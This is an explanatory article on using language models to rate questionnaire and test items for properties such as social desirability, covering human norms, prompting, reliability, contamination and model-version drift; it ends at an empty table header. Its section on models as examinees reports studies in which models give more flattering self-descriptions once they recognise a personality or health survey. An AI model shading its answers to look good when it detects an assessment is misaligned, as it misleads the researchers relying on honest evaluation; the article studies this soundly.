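# Language models as raters of test items, and the bias when rater and examinee share training data

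## What item ratings are for, and who can supply them

An item is one question, statement or task in a test, a questionnaire or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). An item property is a feature of the item rather than of whoever answers it. The exam question "A train covers 90 kilometres in 75 minutes; what is its average speed in kilometres per hour?" has a right answer, 72, and a difficulty, which testers commonly express as the share of some population that answers correctly. The personality statement "Love to help others" has no right answer, but it has a desirability, because most people would think better of somebody who fits it.

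Test builders need to know such properties early because they use them to choose items. An exam full of questions that nearly everyone gets right cannot separate strong candidates from weak ones, and by the day of the exam it is too late to change the questions. Builders can measure difficulty by trying the questions on a sample of people first, but this takes time and shows the questions to people who may pass them on. A rating is a quicker substitute. The rater, who may be a person or a model, reads the item and judges the property without waiting for answers. The person or model that takes the finished test is the examinee.

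Questionnaire builders care about desirability because of socially desirable responding, which is answering to look good instead of describing oneself accurately. Hommel (2023), in *Expanding the methodological toolbox*, follows the psychologist Delroy Paulhus in separating impression management, which is deliberate and aimed at an audience, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers.

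Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, explain the mechanism with two imaginary people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill answers each statement based on the behaviour it describes. Jack also notices how popular the statement is and lets that raise his answer. They answer neutral statements alike, but Jack scores as more extraverted than Jill on flattering ones, and the difference is an artefact of the wording. The distortion therefore requires both a respondent motivated to look good and a flattering item, and the test builder controls only the item.

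One remedy is to rewrite the item. Bäckström and Björklund asked psychology students to make statements from a 100-item questionnaire more neutral, with the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". A panel of 72 students then rated both versions for desirability, and 288 of the 607 usable rewrites scored significantly lower than their originals. In a questionnaire assembled from these, the average correlation between scales for different traits dropped from 0.27 to below 0.1, as expected if a wish to look good had been inflating the correlations. However, the usual index of consistency, which has a maximum of 1, also fell for all five traits, including from 0.70 to 0.52 for openness.

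The other remedy is to change the format. In the Likert format, the examinee rates each statement separately on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and can pick the best-looking answer every time. In the forced-choice format, the examinee compares two or more statements and indicates which fits better. This does little good if one statement is about helping others and the other is about losing one's temper. Desirability matching addresses this by pairing statements with equal desirability ratings, so that neither looks better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), who built a questionnaire of this kind for language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, point out that without careful matching the format still lets desirability drive the choice. The method therefore depends on accurate ratings, because if they are wrong, one statement in a supposedly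 matched pair will still look better.

### Human judges since Edwards

The practice of rating desirability goes back to the psychologist Allen Edwards. In 1953, he had one group of college students rate how desirable a set of traits was, and a second group say which traits were true of themselves. According to Wikipedia's article *Social-desirability bias*, the two sets of responses were very closely correlated, so strangers' ratings could predict how people described themselves. The correlation does not explain why. People may flatter themselves, or most people may in fact be reasonably kind and honest, and presumably both are true to some degree.

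The method has changed little since. *Desirability Judgments and Inventory Responses in the Assessment of Personality* (Messick, 1964) used 145 undergraduates and 54 of Edwards's statements. Over half a century later, *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* used 50 students from a Swedish campus. Across the 14 studies whose ratings Hommel collected, panels ranged from 18 to 581 judges. Test builders have no agreed rule for how many judges they need, or whether the judges should be experts or people like the eventual examinees.

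*An English list of trait words* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) is a careful study that shows how much work collecting ratings can involve. The researchers wanted ratings for 500 adjectives that describe people. They split the words into two lists so that no participant had to rate more than 250, and recruited 200 United States residents for each of four conditions. In two conditions, participants rated how desirable each trait is in the eyes of society, on a scale from −3 to +3. In the other two, they rated how positive or negative the word was for them personally, which can differ because people can dislike what society admires. All participants also rated how easily an observer could see each trait. The researchers tested whether participants had understood the instructions, and included ten nonsense words such as "northeloomed" to catch anyone clicking without reading.

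The median participant took 36.5 minutes. At about $2.50 per 15 minutes, rewards alone come to about $6 per person, or a little under $5,000 for 800 people.

Published averages of this sort are called human norms, and they let the next researcher look a word up instead of recruiting a panel. But newly written statements have no published norms, and questionnaire builders write a lot of them. Hommel cites a 2021 study by Ryan and colleagues that recruited and trained 157 judges to rate 1,470 personality statements.

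One round of rating does not serve every purpose. Ryan and colleagues' work concerned how cultures differ in the traits people admire. Desirability also varies by job. In *Spotting the "ideal" personality response* (2021), 436 respondents judged what an ideal applicant would answer, and the desirability of items differed between jobs even within closely matched sets. A rating made for "an adult in general" may therefore be a poor guide to what a candidate for a particular job will want to claim.

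Ratings from any source can be judged on reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated ratings agree, whether they come from the same judge or different ones. Validity is how far ratings, or the scores on a finished test, reflect what they are meant to measure. Fifty students on one campus could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about what employers in another country admire. Reliability is easier to check because it only takes more ratings. Checking validity requires an outside standard, which for desirability is usually a set of human norms, themselves averages over people who disagree. That disagreement is informative, as Hommel reports that Pavlov and colleagues (2021) built better-balanced forced-choice sets when they took account of it in matching items.

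### Models also drift towards the better-looking answer

Language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text to produce text, are attractive as raters mainly because they could reduce these costs. Hommel trained one on existing human ratings, and it could then rate new items within seconds. But models also serve as examinees. Researchers give them personality questionnaires to describe how they tend to respond, or have them fill in surveys as stand-ins for people. In that role, models show what looks much like socially desirable responding.

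The best-known demonstration is by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits used in much personality research (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models answered on a five-point Likert scale. The researchers varied the number of questions in each prompt from one to 20 and opened a new session for every batch so that nothing carried over. If a model's answers depended only on the content of each statement, batch size should have made no difference.

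GPT-4's personality scores changed substantially when it answered 20 questions at a time instead of one. Agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and conscientiousness from 3.25 to 4.20, while neuroticism, the one trait of the five that people prefer to be low on, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the traits was 1.20 standard deviations of the human population, enough to move an average person past roughly 88 per cent of other people.

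To compare models, Salecha and colleagues compared results for one question with results for ten. GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations on this measure, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Larger and more recent models tended to shift more.

Several further tests provide evidence about the cause. Given five questions picked at random, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify their source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey shifted its answers in the desirable direction even when the prompt held a single question, by about as much as asking five at once. Paraphrasing the statements did not remove the effect, which is evidence against simple recall of familiar wording. Reversing the statements with negations reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations, so a general tendency to agree may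 explain some of the shift but hardly all of it. GPT-4's answers were highly consistent with one another despite the bias, so reliable answers can still be quite inaccurate.

These models have since been replaced, but their successors still describe themselves in flattering terms on most traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, against a human mean of 3.55, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04, though its extraversion was about average. These figures don't show whether GPT-5 would answer differently if the questions came one by one.

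O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the comparison to medicine, using data from April 2025. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini) played "a random member of the public" and filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. O'Malley sent the questions either one per call or all together, and collected 100 complete runs for each combination of model, questionnaire and format.

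In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and questionnaire, scores shifted significantly towards the healthier end when the model received the whole questionnaire at once. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, while o1's fell only from 13.5 to 11.2. Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking.

The cause is harder to identify here than in the personality study. A full questionnaire makes the purpose plain, but it also makes the prompt longer and more clinical in tone, and O'Malley says the design cannot separate these effects. All 14 shifts also brought the scores closer to the general-population averages that O'Malley lists for orientation, because the answers to isolated questions described somebody in unusually poor health. In these data, it is therefore hard to distinguish looking better from looking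 more like an ordinary person. GPT-4's personality scores are harder to explain that way, since with 20 questions at once it ended up well beyond the human averages just quoted for conscientiousness and neuroticism, although on a different questionnaire.

The evidence for a shift is strong. The evidence that it comes from a pattern of answering to impress is fairly good for personality items and weaker for health. Either way, a model can shift towards the better-looking answer only if it has learned something in training about which answer looks better. The model uses the same information when it rates an item's desirability.

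### Who rates for whom

Model ratings can be used in testing in three ways. In the simplest, a model rates items that people will answer. Hommel's rater, for example, was trained on human ratings and is meant for questionnaires that people fill out.

A model may also rate items for other models, or rate items that it will answer itself. Okada and colleagues' study includes both cases. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 personality statements for desirability, built matched pairs from the ratings, and gave the resulting questionnaire to nine models. Two of the nine were the raters. Another four were smaller models from the same model families as the raters, where a model family is the set of models from one developer (here OpenAI or Google) or built on one base model. The remaining three were Claude models from Anthropic, whose models were not used as raters.

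Psychologists have faced a similar problem with human raters. In 1964, Messick had students rate the desirability of statements and also answer the same statements about themselves, to find out how far the two tasks reflected the same differences in personality. With people, a test builder can easily separate the tasks by taking the ratings from one group and the answers from another, as Edwards did. Using one model to rate and another to answer does not separate them in the same way if both models learned from largely the same text.

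When people take the test, a mistake in the model's ratings is ordinary measurement error. It is unlikely to recur in their answers, and comparing the ratings with human norms can expose it. When the examinee is the rater itself, or another model with similar training data, its answers may reflect the same mistake. This is shared error, meaning that rater and examinee both depart in the same way from the human value of an item property. The examinee's answers can then appear to confirm ratings that people would reject.

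## Collecting ratings from a language model

A researcher can get item ratings from a language model by prompting or by fine-tuning. Prompting means sending a general model such as GPT-5 an instruction, a scale and an item, and recording the number it returns. Fine-tuning means training a model further on items that people have rated, until it can predict ratings for new items. Hommel's desirability rater is a fine-tuned model.

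Prompting can begin without any human ratings, but fine-tuning needs many. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give practical advice on rating single words for properties such as familiarity, and most of it also applies to personality statements. They report that fine-tuning for age of acquisition, the age at which people learn a word, gained little beyond about 2,000 human ratings. With that many ratings in Spanish, the model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. In English, the ratings helped little, perhaps because models see so much English in training that prompting already worked well, or because the training data already included the English ratings.

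It therefore makes sense to prompt first, and to fine-tune only if the prompted ratings match human ones poorly. A more powerful model won't necessarily help, as Conde and colleagues got worse word ratings from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o mini. They recommend using the developer's programming interface rather than a chat website, where earlier messages and hidden instructions can influence the answers. Cost is seldom an obstacle. By their calculation, rating 100,000 words with GPT-4o mini would cost $2.19 at 2025 prices, a tiny fraction of what Britz and colleagues paid people to rate 500.

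### Wording the request

A prompt has to tell the model which property to judge. Conde and colleagues compared a one-line request to rate a word's familiarity from 1 to 7 with a longer prompt. The longer prompt defined familiarity as how often you see or hear the word and how easily you recognise it, and told the model to answer as a native speaker of English. With the one-line request, the model gave the worst ratings of any prompt they tried, and for many words it added unwanted text before the number.

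The native speaker in the longer prompt is a reference person. A word that is familiar to an adult may be unknown to a child, so a prompt that doesn't specify a person leaves open whose familiarity the model rates. Desirability ratings also need a reference person, because desirability varies between cultures and jobs. Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro "how desirable you think each trait or characteristic is for an adult person". They took the wording from earlier studies with human judges, which makes the ratings easier to compare with human ones. But "an adult person" doesn't specify a country or occupation, and Okada and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings for other languages, cultures and fields of use.

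Their scale ran from 1 to 9, with the odd numbers labeled very undesirable, undesirable, neutral, desirable and very desirable. Finer scales do not always produce finer ratings. When Conde and colleagues asked for familiarity ratings from 10 to 70 instead of 1 to 7, the ratings got worse. In other work, GPT-4o still mostly gave whole numbers when the prompt allowed decimals.

Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, did raise the correlation with human familiarity ratings, by up to 0.10. Before a model outputs a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some developers let users see these probabilities. Suppose a model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4. Its most likely answer is 4, but the weighted average is 4.3, which reflects that 5 is more probable than 3.

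Examples can also help. The best prompt overall included familiarity ratings of 2 for "imam", 4 for "theology" and 7 for "fridge". But examples push the model towards what the researcher already expects, so Conde and colleagues would include them only if they improve the correlation appreciably, say by 0.05.

Some effects of prompt format are hard to predict. For example, removing the colon and quotation marks around the word to be rated lowered the correlation by 0.12. Researchers can only find out whether a prompt works by comparing its ratings with human ones. A researcher who tries a dozen prompts should test the best one on human ratings that weren't used to choose it, because it may have come out ahead by chance.

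### Batches, order and repetition

Conde and colleagues recommend sending each item in a separate request, so that no rating can influence the next. Okada and colleagues sent 25 at a time. For each repetition, their script shuffled 100 personality statements, cut the list into four blocks of 25, and sent each block as a new request with no conversation history. The model had to return exactly 25 whole numbers. Thirty repetitions came to 120 requests and 3,000 ratings per model, where single statements would have required 3,000 requests. They then averaged all the ratings, so each statement's desirability score is the mean of 60 numbers, 30 from each model. (They later dropped two statements about voting, which left the 98 they used to build the questionnaire.)

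Shuffling matters because a statement's neighbours may affect its rating. "Don't talk a lot" might look better just after "Cut others to pieces" than just after "Respect others". Shuffling changes the neighbours each time, so their influence mostly averages out instead of distorting every rating in the same way, as it would in a fixed order. It cannot remove the influence of the pool as a whole, because every statement still appears among others from the same 100.

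Conde and colleagues suggest rating the list in two different orders to test for order effects. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings suggests that the ratings depend on the neighbouring items, or that the items differ too little for the model to tell them apart. Okada and colleagues' repetitions exceed this threshold, with average correlations of 0.976 for GPT-5 and 0.980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they don't report a comparison between rating statements in batches and rating them singly. Batch size had a large effect on how models described themselves in the study by Salecha and colleagues, and it may also affect how they rate desirability.

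Rating items in batches can also assign ratings to the wrong items. Conde and colleagues sometimes saw a model skip a word, which puts every later rating in the wrong place. They suggest having the model return each word along with its rating. Okada and colleagues asked only for numbers and checked that there were 25, which detects a skipped statement but not two ratings in the wrong order. Such errors must have been rare. The list was shuffled, so a misplaced rating would land on an unrelated statement, and frequent errors would have kept the repetitions from agreeing as well as they did.

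How many times to repeat a request depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so repeating the request adds little. At higher temperatures, the answers vary, and their average is more stable than a single answer. Okada and colleagues used each developer's default temperature and averaged the answers.

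### What averaging removes

The ratings were highly reliable. Okada and colleagues measured agreement across repetitions with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which reaches 1 only if repeated ratings are identical. For a single repetition, the ICC was 0.975 for GPT-5 and 0.980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the average of 30 repetitions, it exceeded 0.999 for both. The two models' average ratings of the 100 statements correlated at 0.993.

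These figures say little about validity. A model's rating of a statement can be written as

rating = human value + systematic error + noise

where the systematic error is the same every time the model rates that statement and the noise differs from one repetition to the next. Averaging *n* independent repetitions divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n* and leaves the other two terms alone. The 60 statements in the finished questionnaire have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and with that spread an ICC of 0.975 implies noise of roughly half a point in a single rating. After 30 repetitions, less than a tenth of a point remains. But if GPT-5 rates statements about staying calm a full point higher than people would, the average of 30 ratings is a full point too high, and so is the average of 3,000.

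Sixty ratings from two models are not equivalent to ratings from 60 people. People differ in upbringing and taste, so their individual errors partly cancel, whereas repeated ratings from one model all come from the same training. Conde and colleagues consider it an open question how to analyze such data statistically, and note that a single answer from a model may be more like the average of several people's answers than like one person's.

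A second model from a different developer is a better safeguard, because it can cancel errors that only one of the models makes. Here the two models' ratings correlated at 0.993, which left very little to cancel. The models may have agreed because both were close to the human values or because both had picked up the same errors from similar text, and their agreement can't show which.

To compare the models with people, Okada and colleagues drew 100 adjectives at random from the 500 published by Britz and colleagues and had each model rate the desirability of each adjective ten times. Both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.93 to 0.97). This is good evidence that the models can tell desirable traits from undesirable ones much as people do.

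The comparison on adjectives is weaker evidence about the statements in the questionnaire. Single adjectives are simpler than sentences, and the adjective norms had been public since 2022, so the models may have seen them in training. The questions also differed slightly, because the human judges rated what society finds desirable and the prompt asked what "you" think.

Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variation in the models' ratings unexplained. If the same correlation held for the statements, a model's rating would typically differ from the value predicted from human ratings by about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale, partly because of noise in the human averages. Okada and colleagues later paired statements whose desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18 points, but this check doesn't show that the ratings are precise enough to support such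 close matches.

### Ratings at the ends of the scale

"Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both averaged 9.00 and became one of the matched pairs. Since 9 is the maximum, all 60 ratings of each item must have been 9. "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" got the same score. People might well admire respect for others more than calmness, but the scale has a ceiling effect and cannot register a difference between items that both get the top mark.

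The ratings also show a floor effect at the bottom of the scale. "Cut others to pieces" scored 1.00 and "Dislike myself" scored 1.02, so 59 of the second statement's 60 ratings were 1. Most people would presumably think worse of a cruel person than of an unhappy one, so an examinee trying to make a good impression could find it quite easy to choose between the two statements despite their near-identical scores.

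A milder version of the problem occurs in between. Ten of the 60 statements scored within a tenth of a point of 8, probably because nearly every rating was an 8. If a model always rounds 7.6 for one statement and 8.4 for another to 8, averaging can't recover the difference. A little noise would help, because ratings that varied between 7 and 8 for the first statement and between 8 and 9 for the second would have different averages.

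Large human panels are less prone to this because at least one person will usually give less than the top mark. With a model, the researcher might add stronger labels at both ends of the scale or use the probability-weighted averages described above, though weighting won't help if the model puts all its probability on 9. For pairs that matter, the researcher could ask the model directly which of the two statements is more desirable, which would at least allow a difference to appear. The researcher would need to check any of these changes against human ratings, because the wider familiarity scale did so badly.

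### Differences between models and versions

Ratings also depend on which model gives them. The most detailed evidence comes from essay grading. Essays are answers, not items, so the findings apply to item ratings only by analogy, but the procedure is similar in that a model reads a text, applies written criteria and returns a number. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four developers grade student essays in Portuguese and English, three times each, and fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

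The models differed widely in severity, meaning how harshly a grader marks on average. On 977 Brazilian practice essays marked from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. In the English essay sets, the spread in severity among the models was 8 to 15 times the spread implied by the difference between the two trained human graders.

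Repeated grading helped here only as the equation above predicts. One or two gradings per essay were enough to make a model's scores highly consistent. But even after three gradings, the best model's error was smaller than the disagreement between two trained people in only one of the four English sets.

For desirability matching, a rater's severity is harmless as long as the same raters judge every statement. If a model rates everything half a point too high, statements that were equal remain equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the scale in much the same way. The ICC between their average ratings was 0.989, and it would have been lower if one had been consistently harsher. Differences in severity become a problem when a test builder has one model rate the first half of an item pool and another the second half, then compares items across the halves.

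An update to the model can have the same effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points. The direction varied even within the Sonnet line, where Sonnet 4.5 had been 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4. A shift of 133 points is 13 per cent of the range, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 9. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so Sunkavalli could not separate changes in the models from changes in how the platform ran them.

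Sonnet 4 then dropped out of the study when its provider closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's, after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones. Every model had to regrade 12 fixed essays at intervals, so Sunkavalli noticed when Sonnet 4 stopped responding. Regrading 20 essays with the old and new versions of a model gave at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of four of the five shifts in severity. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A test builder could do the same with a fixed set of statements, although the number needed would depend on how much the ratings of individual statements change between versions.

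Okada and colleagues collected their ratings on 14 and 15 December 2025. They recorded GPT-5 by a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but Gemini only as "gemini-2.5-pro". An undated name like this can later refer to a different model. Google (2026) reports that requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google announced on 2 November 2026 that it would also redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to newer models from 1 December. The catalogue entry *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2026) names Gemini 3.8 Flash as the replacement. Anyone who reruns the original script after that date may get a full set of ratings with no error message, even though half of them come from a model that Okada and colleagues never tested.

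In July 2026, Google deprecated the temperature setting, which researchers had relied on to make ratings repeatable. Because settings can change, a record of the ratings should include the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and all settings. Conde and colleagues also advise keeping a dated copy of the ratings, because the model may no longer be available to reproduce them. They recommend comparing the ratings with human ratings again after every new run, even if the program worked well before.

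## Checking the ratings against human judgement

Researchers check a model's ratings by having it rate items that people have already rated, then correlating the two sets. Hommel ran an early test of this kind for desirability. A literature search produced 234 publications, of which 14 gave usable average ratings of adjectives or statements in English or German, the oldest from 1968. Because the studies used different scales, Hommel standardised the ratings within each questionnaire, so each value shows how far an item lies above or below its questionnaire's average.

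Hommel started with a model that other researchers had trained to classify tweets as negative, neutral or positive. Sentiment is similar to desirability but not the same. "Misses an old friend" sounds sad, but few people would think less of somebody for it. Hommel therefore trained the model further on 2,740 items that people had rated for desirability, then compared its ratings of 521 other items with the human averages. The correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for sentiment alone. Agreement was about the same for English and German items, for personality statements and other content, and for ratings by laypeople and psychology students. Some of the 521 items came from a validation set, which researchers normally use to decide when to stop training, so the test may not have been fully independent of the training.

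A correlation of 0.80 is high enough for sorting items roughly but not for matching them closely. The typical error was about 60 per cent of the standard deviation of the human ratings. For 31 items (6 per cent), including "self-centered", the error was at least twice that size. A bell-shaped distribution of errors would include nearly as many large ones, so the number alone is not alarming. However, Hommel found no clear pattern in the errors, so a test builder can't tell in advance which items to distrust.

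### New words and a general-purpose model

In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) tried the same model on new material. They asked 187 German speakers to describe themselves and other people they liked or disliked, and kept 876 of the resulting adjectives. Another 456 people each rated about 175 of these words from 0 to 100 on a single property, such as desirability, so every word received about 15 ratings per property.

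The ratings from Hommel's model correlated at 0.92 with human desirability ratings on 369 words that also occurred in its training data, but at only 0.65 on the 505 new words, where the researchers had expected 0.80. The model also rated favourable new words as more extreme than unfavourable ones, whereas the human raters did the opposite.

Leistner and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the instructions and scale the human raters had received, and had it rate every word 15 times. Its average desirability ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones across the whole list. They were also more extreme, with a standard deviation of 31.9 points against 27.6 for people. This wider spread, like differences in severity among essay graders, does little harm to desirability matching as long as the same rater judges every item.

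A single human judge provides a benchmark for these correlations. The average of about 15 judges had a reliability of 0.98 for desirability. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the number of judges to the reliability of their average, implies that one judge's ratings would correlate at about 0.87 with the average of a very large panel. GPT-4o did better than a single judge, and roughly as well as the average of four. Hommel's model did worse than a single judge on the new words. Hommel suggested that 0.80 probably exceeds the agreement among judges in most studies. That may be true of two individual judges, whose ratings would correlate at about 0.76 here by the same formula, but a method meant to replace a panel should meet a higher standard.

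The mix of words also made a high correlation easier to reach. The human desirability ratings formed two clusters, one of clearly good words and one of clearly bad ones. If half the words averaged 20 and the other half 72, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half, the overall spread would be about the same as in the human ratings. A crude rater that gave every bad word one score and every good word another would then reach a correlation of 0.93 without distinguishing "reliable" from "kind-hearted". These numbers are hypothetical, and GPT-4o surely does more than this. But anyone pairing two flattering statements needs the correlation among flattering statements alone, which is likely to be lower than 0.95.

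In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), models and 198 people rated six profiles of imaginary people. The models and human raters put the profiles in a consistent order, though some models gave higher or lower ratings overall. However, the researchers had designed the profiles to be attractive, mixed or unattractive, so the differences between them were large. The result may not extend to desirability matching, which depends on small differences.

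Even with all 876 words included, a word's average human rating typically differed by about 9 points from the value predicted from GPT-4o's rating. Noise in the human averages alone would produce a difference of only about 4 points.

### Properties other than desirability

GPT-4o did less well on the other five properties that Leistner and colleagues studied.

| Property | What the raters judged | Reliability of human averages | GPT-4o's correlation with people | Correlation after correction |
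|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | How positive a light the word sheds on a person | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Base rate | How many people the word applies to | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Observability | How easily others can see the trait | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Stability | How lasting the word implies the behaviour is | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Importance | How much it matters to know this about someone | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
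| Abstractness | How wide a range of behaviour the word covers | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The last column corrects for unreliability. An average of 15 people still contains some noise, and even a perfect model couldn't predict noise. The highest correlation that two sets of ratings can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so the correction divides the observed correlation by that ceiling:

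corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of model ratings)

For base rate, this gives 0.66 / √(0.73 × 0.99), or 0.78, which estimates how well GPT-4o's ratings would agree with the average of a very large panel. The correction makes comparisons between properties fairer, because people agree much more about desirability than about base rate. It doesn't remove systematic error or improve the ratings themselves.

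Even after correction, the correlation for abstractness was only 0.31. The human raters agreed poorly with one another about it, perhaps because the concept is vague. GPT-4o's 15 ratings agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97, but they seem to have measured something other than abstractness, since they correlated more strongly with human ratings of importance (0.41) than of abstractness (0.23).

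GPT-4o's base-rate ratings also partly reflected desirability. Before correction, they correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of how desirable the words are and at 0.66 with human ratings of how common the traits are. People make the same association, but less strongly, since their ratings of the two properties correlated at 0.46. A researcher who used GPT-4o to find traits that apply to many people would therefore get too many flattering ones.

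Some errors came from reading a word too literally. The stability scale rated whether a word implies a lasting characteristic. GPT-4o gave "unstable" one of its lowest ratings, even though a person can be unstable for decades.

When model and human ratings disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. A trait's base rate is a matter of fact, at least in principle, and people may misjudge how common kindness or bigotry is. Leistner and colleagues point out that models might capture some properties better than a sample of human raters. They propose comparing how well each set of ratings predicts something else, such as how people actually describe one another. Models have less room to outdo people on desirability, which consists of what people think. A model could be closer to the whole population's view than a panel of 30 students is, but it couldn't be more accurate than the population itself.

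Prompted ratings can also fail completely. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples generally made ratings agree with human data across the properties the paper covers. Leistner and colleagues suggest that desirability may be unusually easy for models to rate because so much human communication expresses approval or disapproval. Good agreement on desirability is therefore weak evidence of agreement on any other property, and each property needs its own check.

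### Ratings the model may have read

These checks assume that the model worked out its ratings instead of remembering them. That assumption can fail if there is contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained test items, scoring keys or human norms. For example, a model that has read a table in which "reliable" scores 92 out of 100 could repeat that score. Having read the word "reliable" many times is not a problem, since that is how the model learned what the word means.

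A test builder usually wants a model to rate new items, and checks its ratings of old items against human ratings to estimate how accurate the new ones will be. A model that remembers the human ratings will pass this check but may still rate new items badly. Remembering does no harm if the builder only wants ratings for words already in the table, but then the builder could use the table without the model.

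The clearest example is Hommel's model, whose correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 on old words to 0.65 on new ones. The shared variation therefore fell from 85 per cent to 42 per cent. If Leistner and colleagues had pooled the two groups of words, they would have found a correlation of about 0.76, assuming the groups had similar averages and spreads, and this would have overstated how well the model rates new words.

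The gap would probably be smaller for a general-purpose model. Hommel deliberately trained the model on these ratings, while a table of norms may appear only a few times among the trillions of words in the training text of a model like GPT-4o. The two groups of words may also differ in difficulty, because words on older lists could be more common or clearer in meaning. The correlation was 0.80 for the 521 items in Hommel's own test, which were also absent from the training set. Those items came from the same studies as the training data, so the further drop to 0.65 may be due to new material and new judges.

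Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4o's training data. Leistner and colleagues assumed that it included all the words, and so reported one correlation for the full list. Their averages appeared in a journal only in 2025, after GPT-4o's release, so the training data probably did not include them. But it may well have included older ratings of the 369 words that Hommel took from published studies. Calculating GPT-4o's correlation separately for those words and for the other 505 would be informative. If the two correlations were equally high, memory of the older ratings would be an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o's success.

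Conde and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the problem:

- With a fully open model, whose developer publishes the training data, researchers can search the data for the norms and use different ones if they find them.
- With any model, they can collect human ratings themselves and run the check before publishing them.
- They can use norms published after the model's cutoff date, the point at which its training data is supposed to end, although outsiders can't verify that date.
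- They can apply statistical tests for whether a model has seen a particular text, but these tests sometimes miss texts that it has seen.

New human ratings are the most convincing option and don't cost very much. Conde and colleagues estimate that people can rate about 1,000 words per hour. They advise starting with 12 raters and calculating the reliability of the average rating, which should exceed 0.8. At exactly 0.8, even a perfect model would be expected to correlate at only 0.89 with the average human ratings. If 12 raters reach 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that it takes 32 to reach 0.8. (Conde and colleagues' worked example gives about 19 because of an arithmetic error.) They would like human ratings for a few thousand words, but 100 words and about 20 raters were enough for one set of emotional ratings that other evidence already supported.

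Hommel's sources include average ratings from 42 judges for 239 personality statements from the International Personality Item Pool, the public collection that also supplied the statements in Okada and colleagues' study. Comparing a model's ratings with these averages would be a more direct test than comparing its ratings of single adjectives with human ones. But the averages have been available for years, so a high correlation could arise because the model saw them in training. New human ratings of a few dozen newly written statements would be better evidence.

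Conde and colleagues go further and recommend that, for now, researchers not rely on model ratings for items that have no human ratings. Following this strictly would remove most of the savings. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the last step of their own procedure, where a fine-tuned model rates words without human data. A workable compromise is to validate the method on a random sample of the items it will be used for, and to accept that individual ratings outside the sample may still be wrong.

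### Questionnaires the examinee may have read

Like norms, many personality questionnaires are available on the internet, in full and with scoring instructions. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' knowledge of four of them: the 44-item Big Five Inventory and questionnaires on values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

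The researchers gave each model five tasks. In the first, the model received only the name of the questionnaire and the number of an item, and had to reproduce the item. A program then measured how similar the answer was in meaning to the original, with 1 for identical texts. In the second task, the model had to fill in a missing keyword. The third was to name the trait that an item measures, and the fourth was to state how many points each answer option earns. In the fifth, the model received a target score for an item and had to choose the answer that would produce it.

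| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
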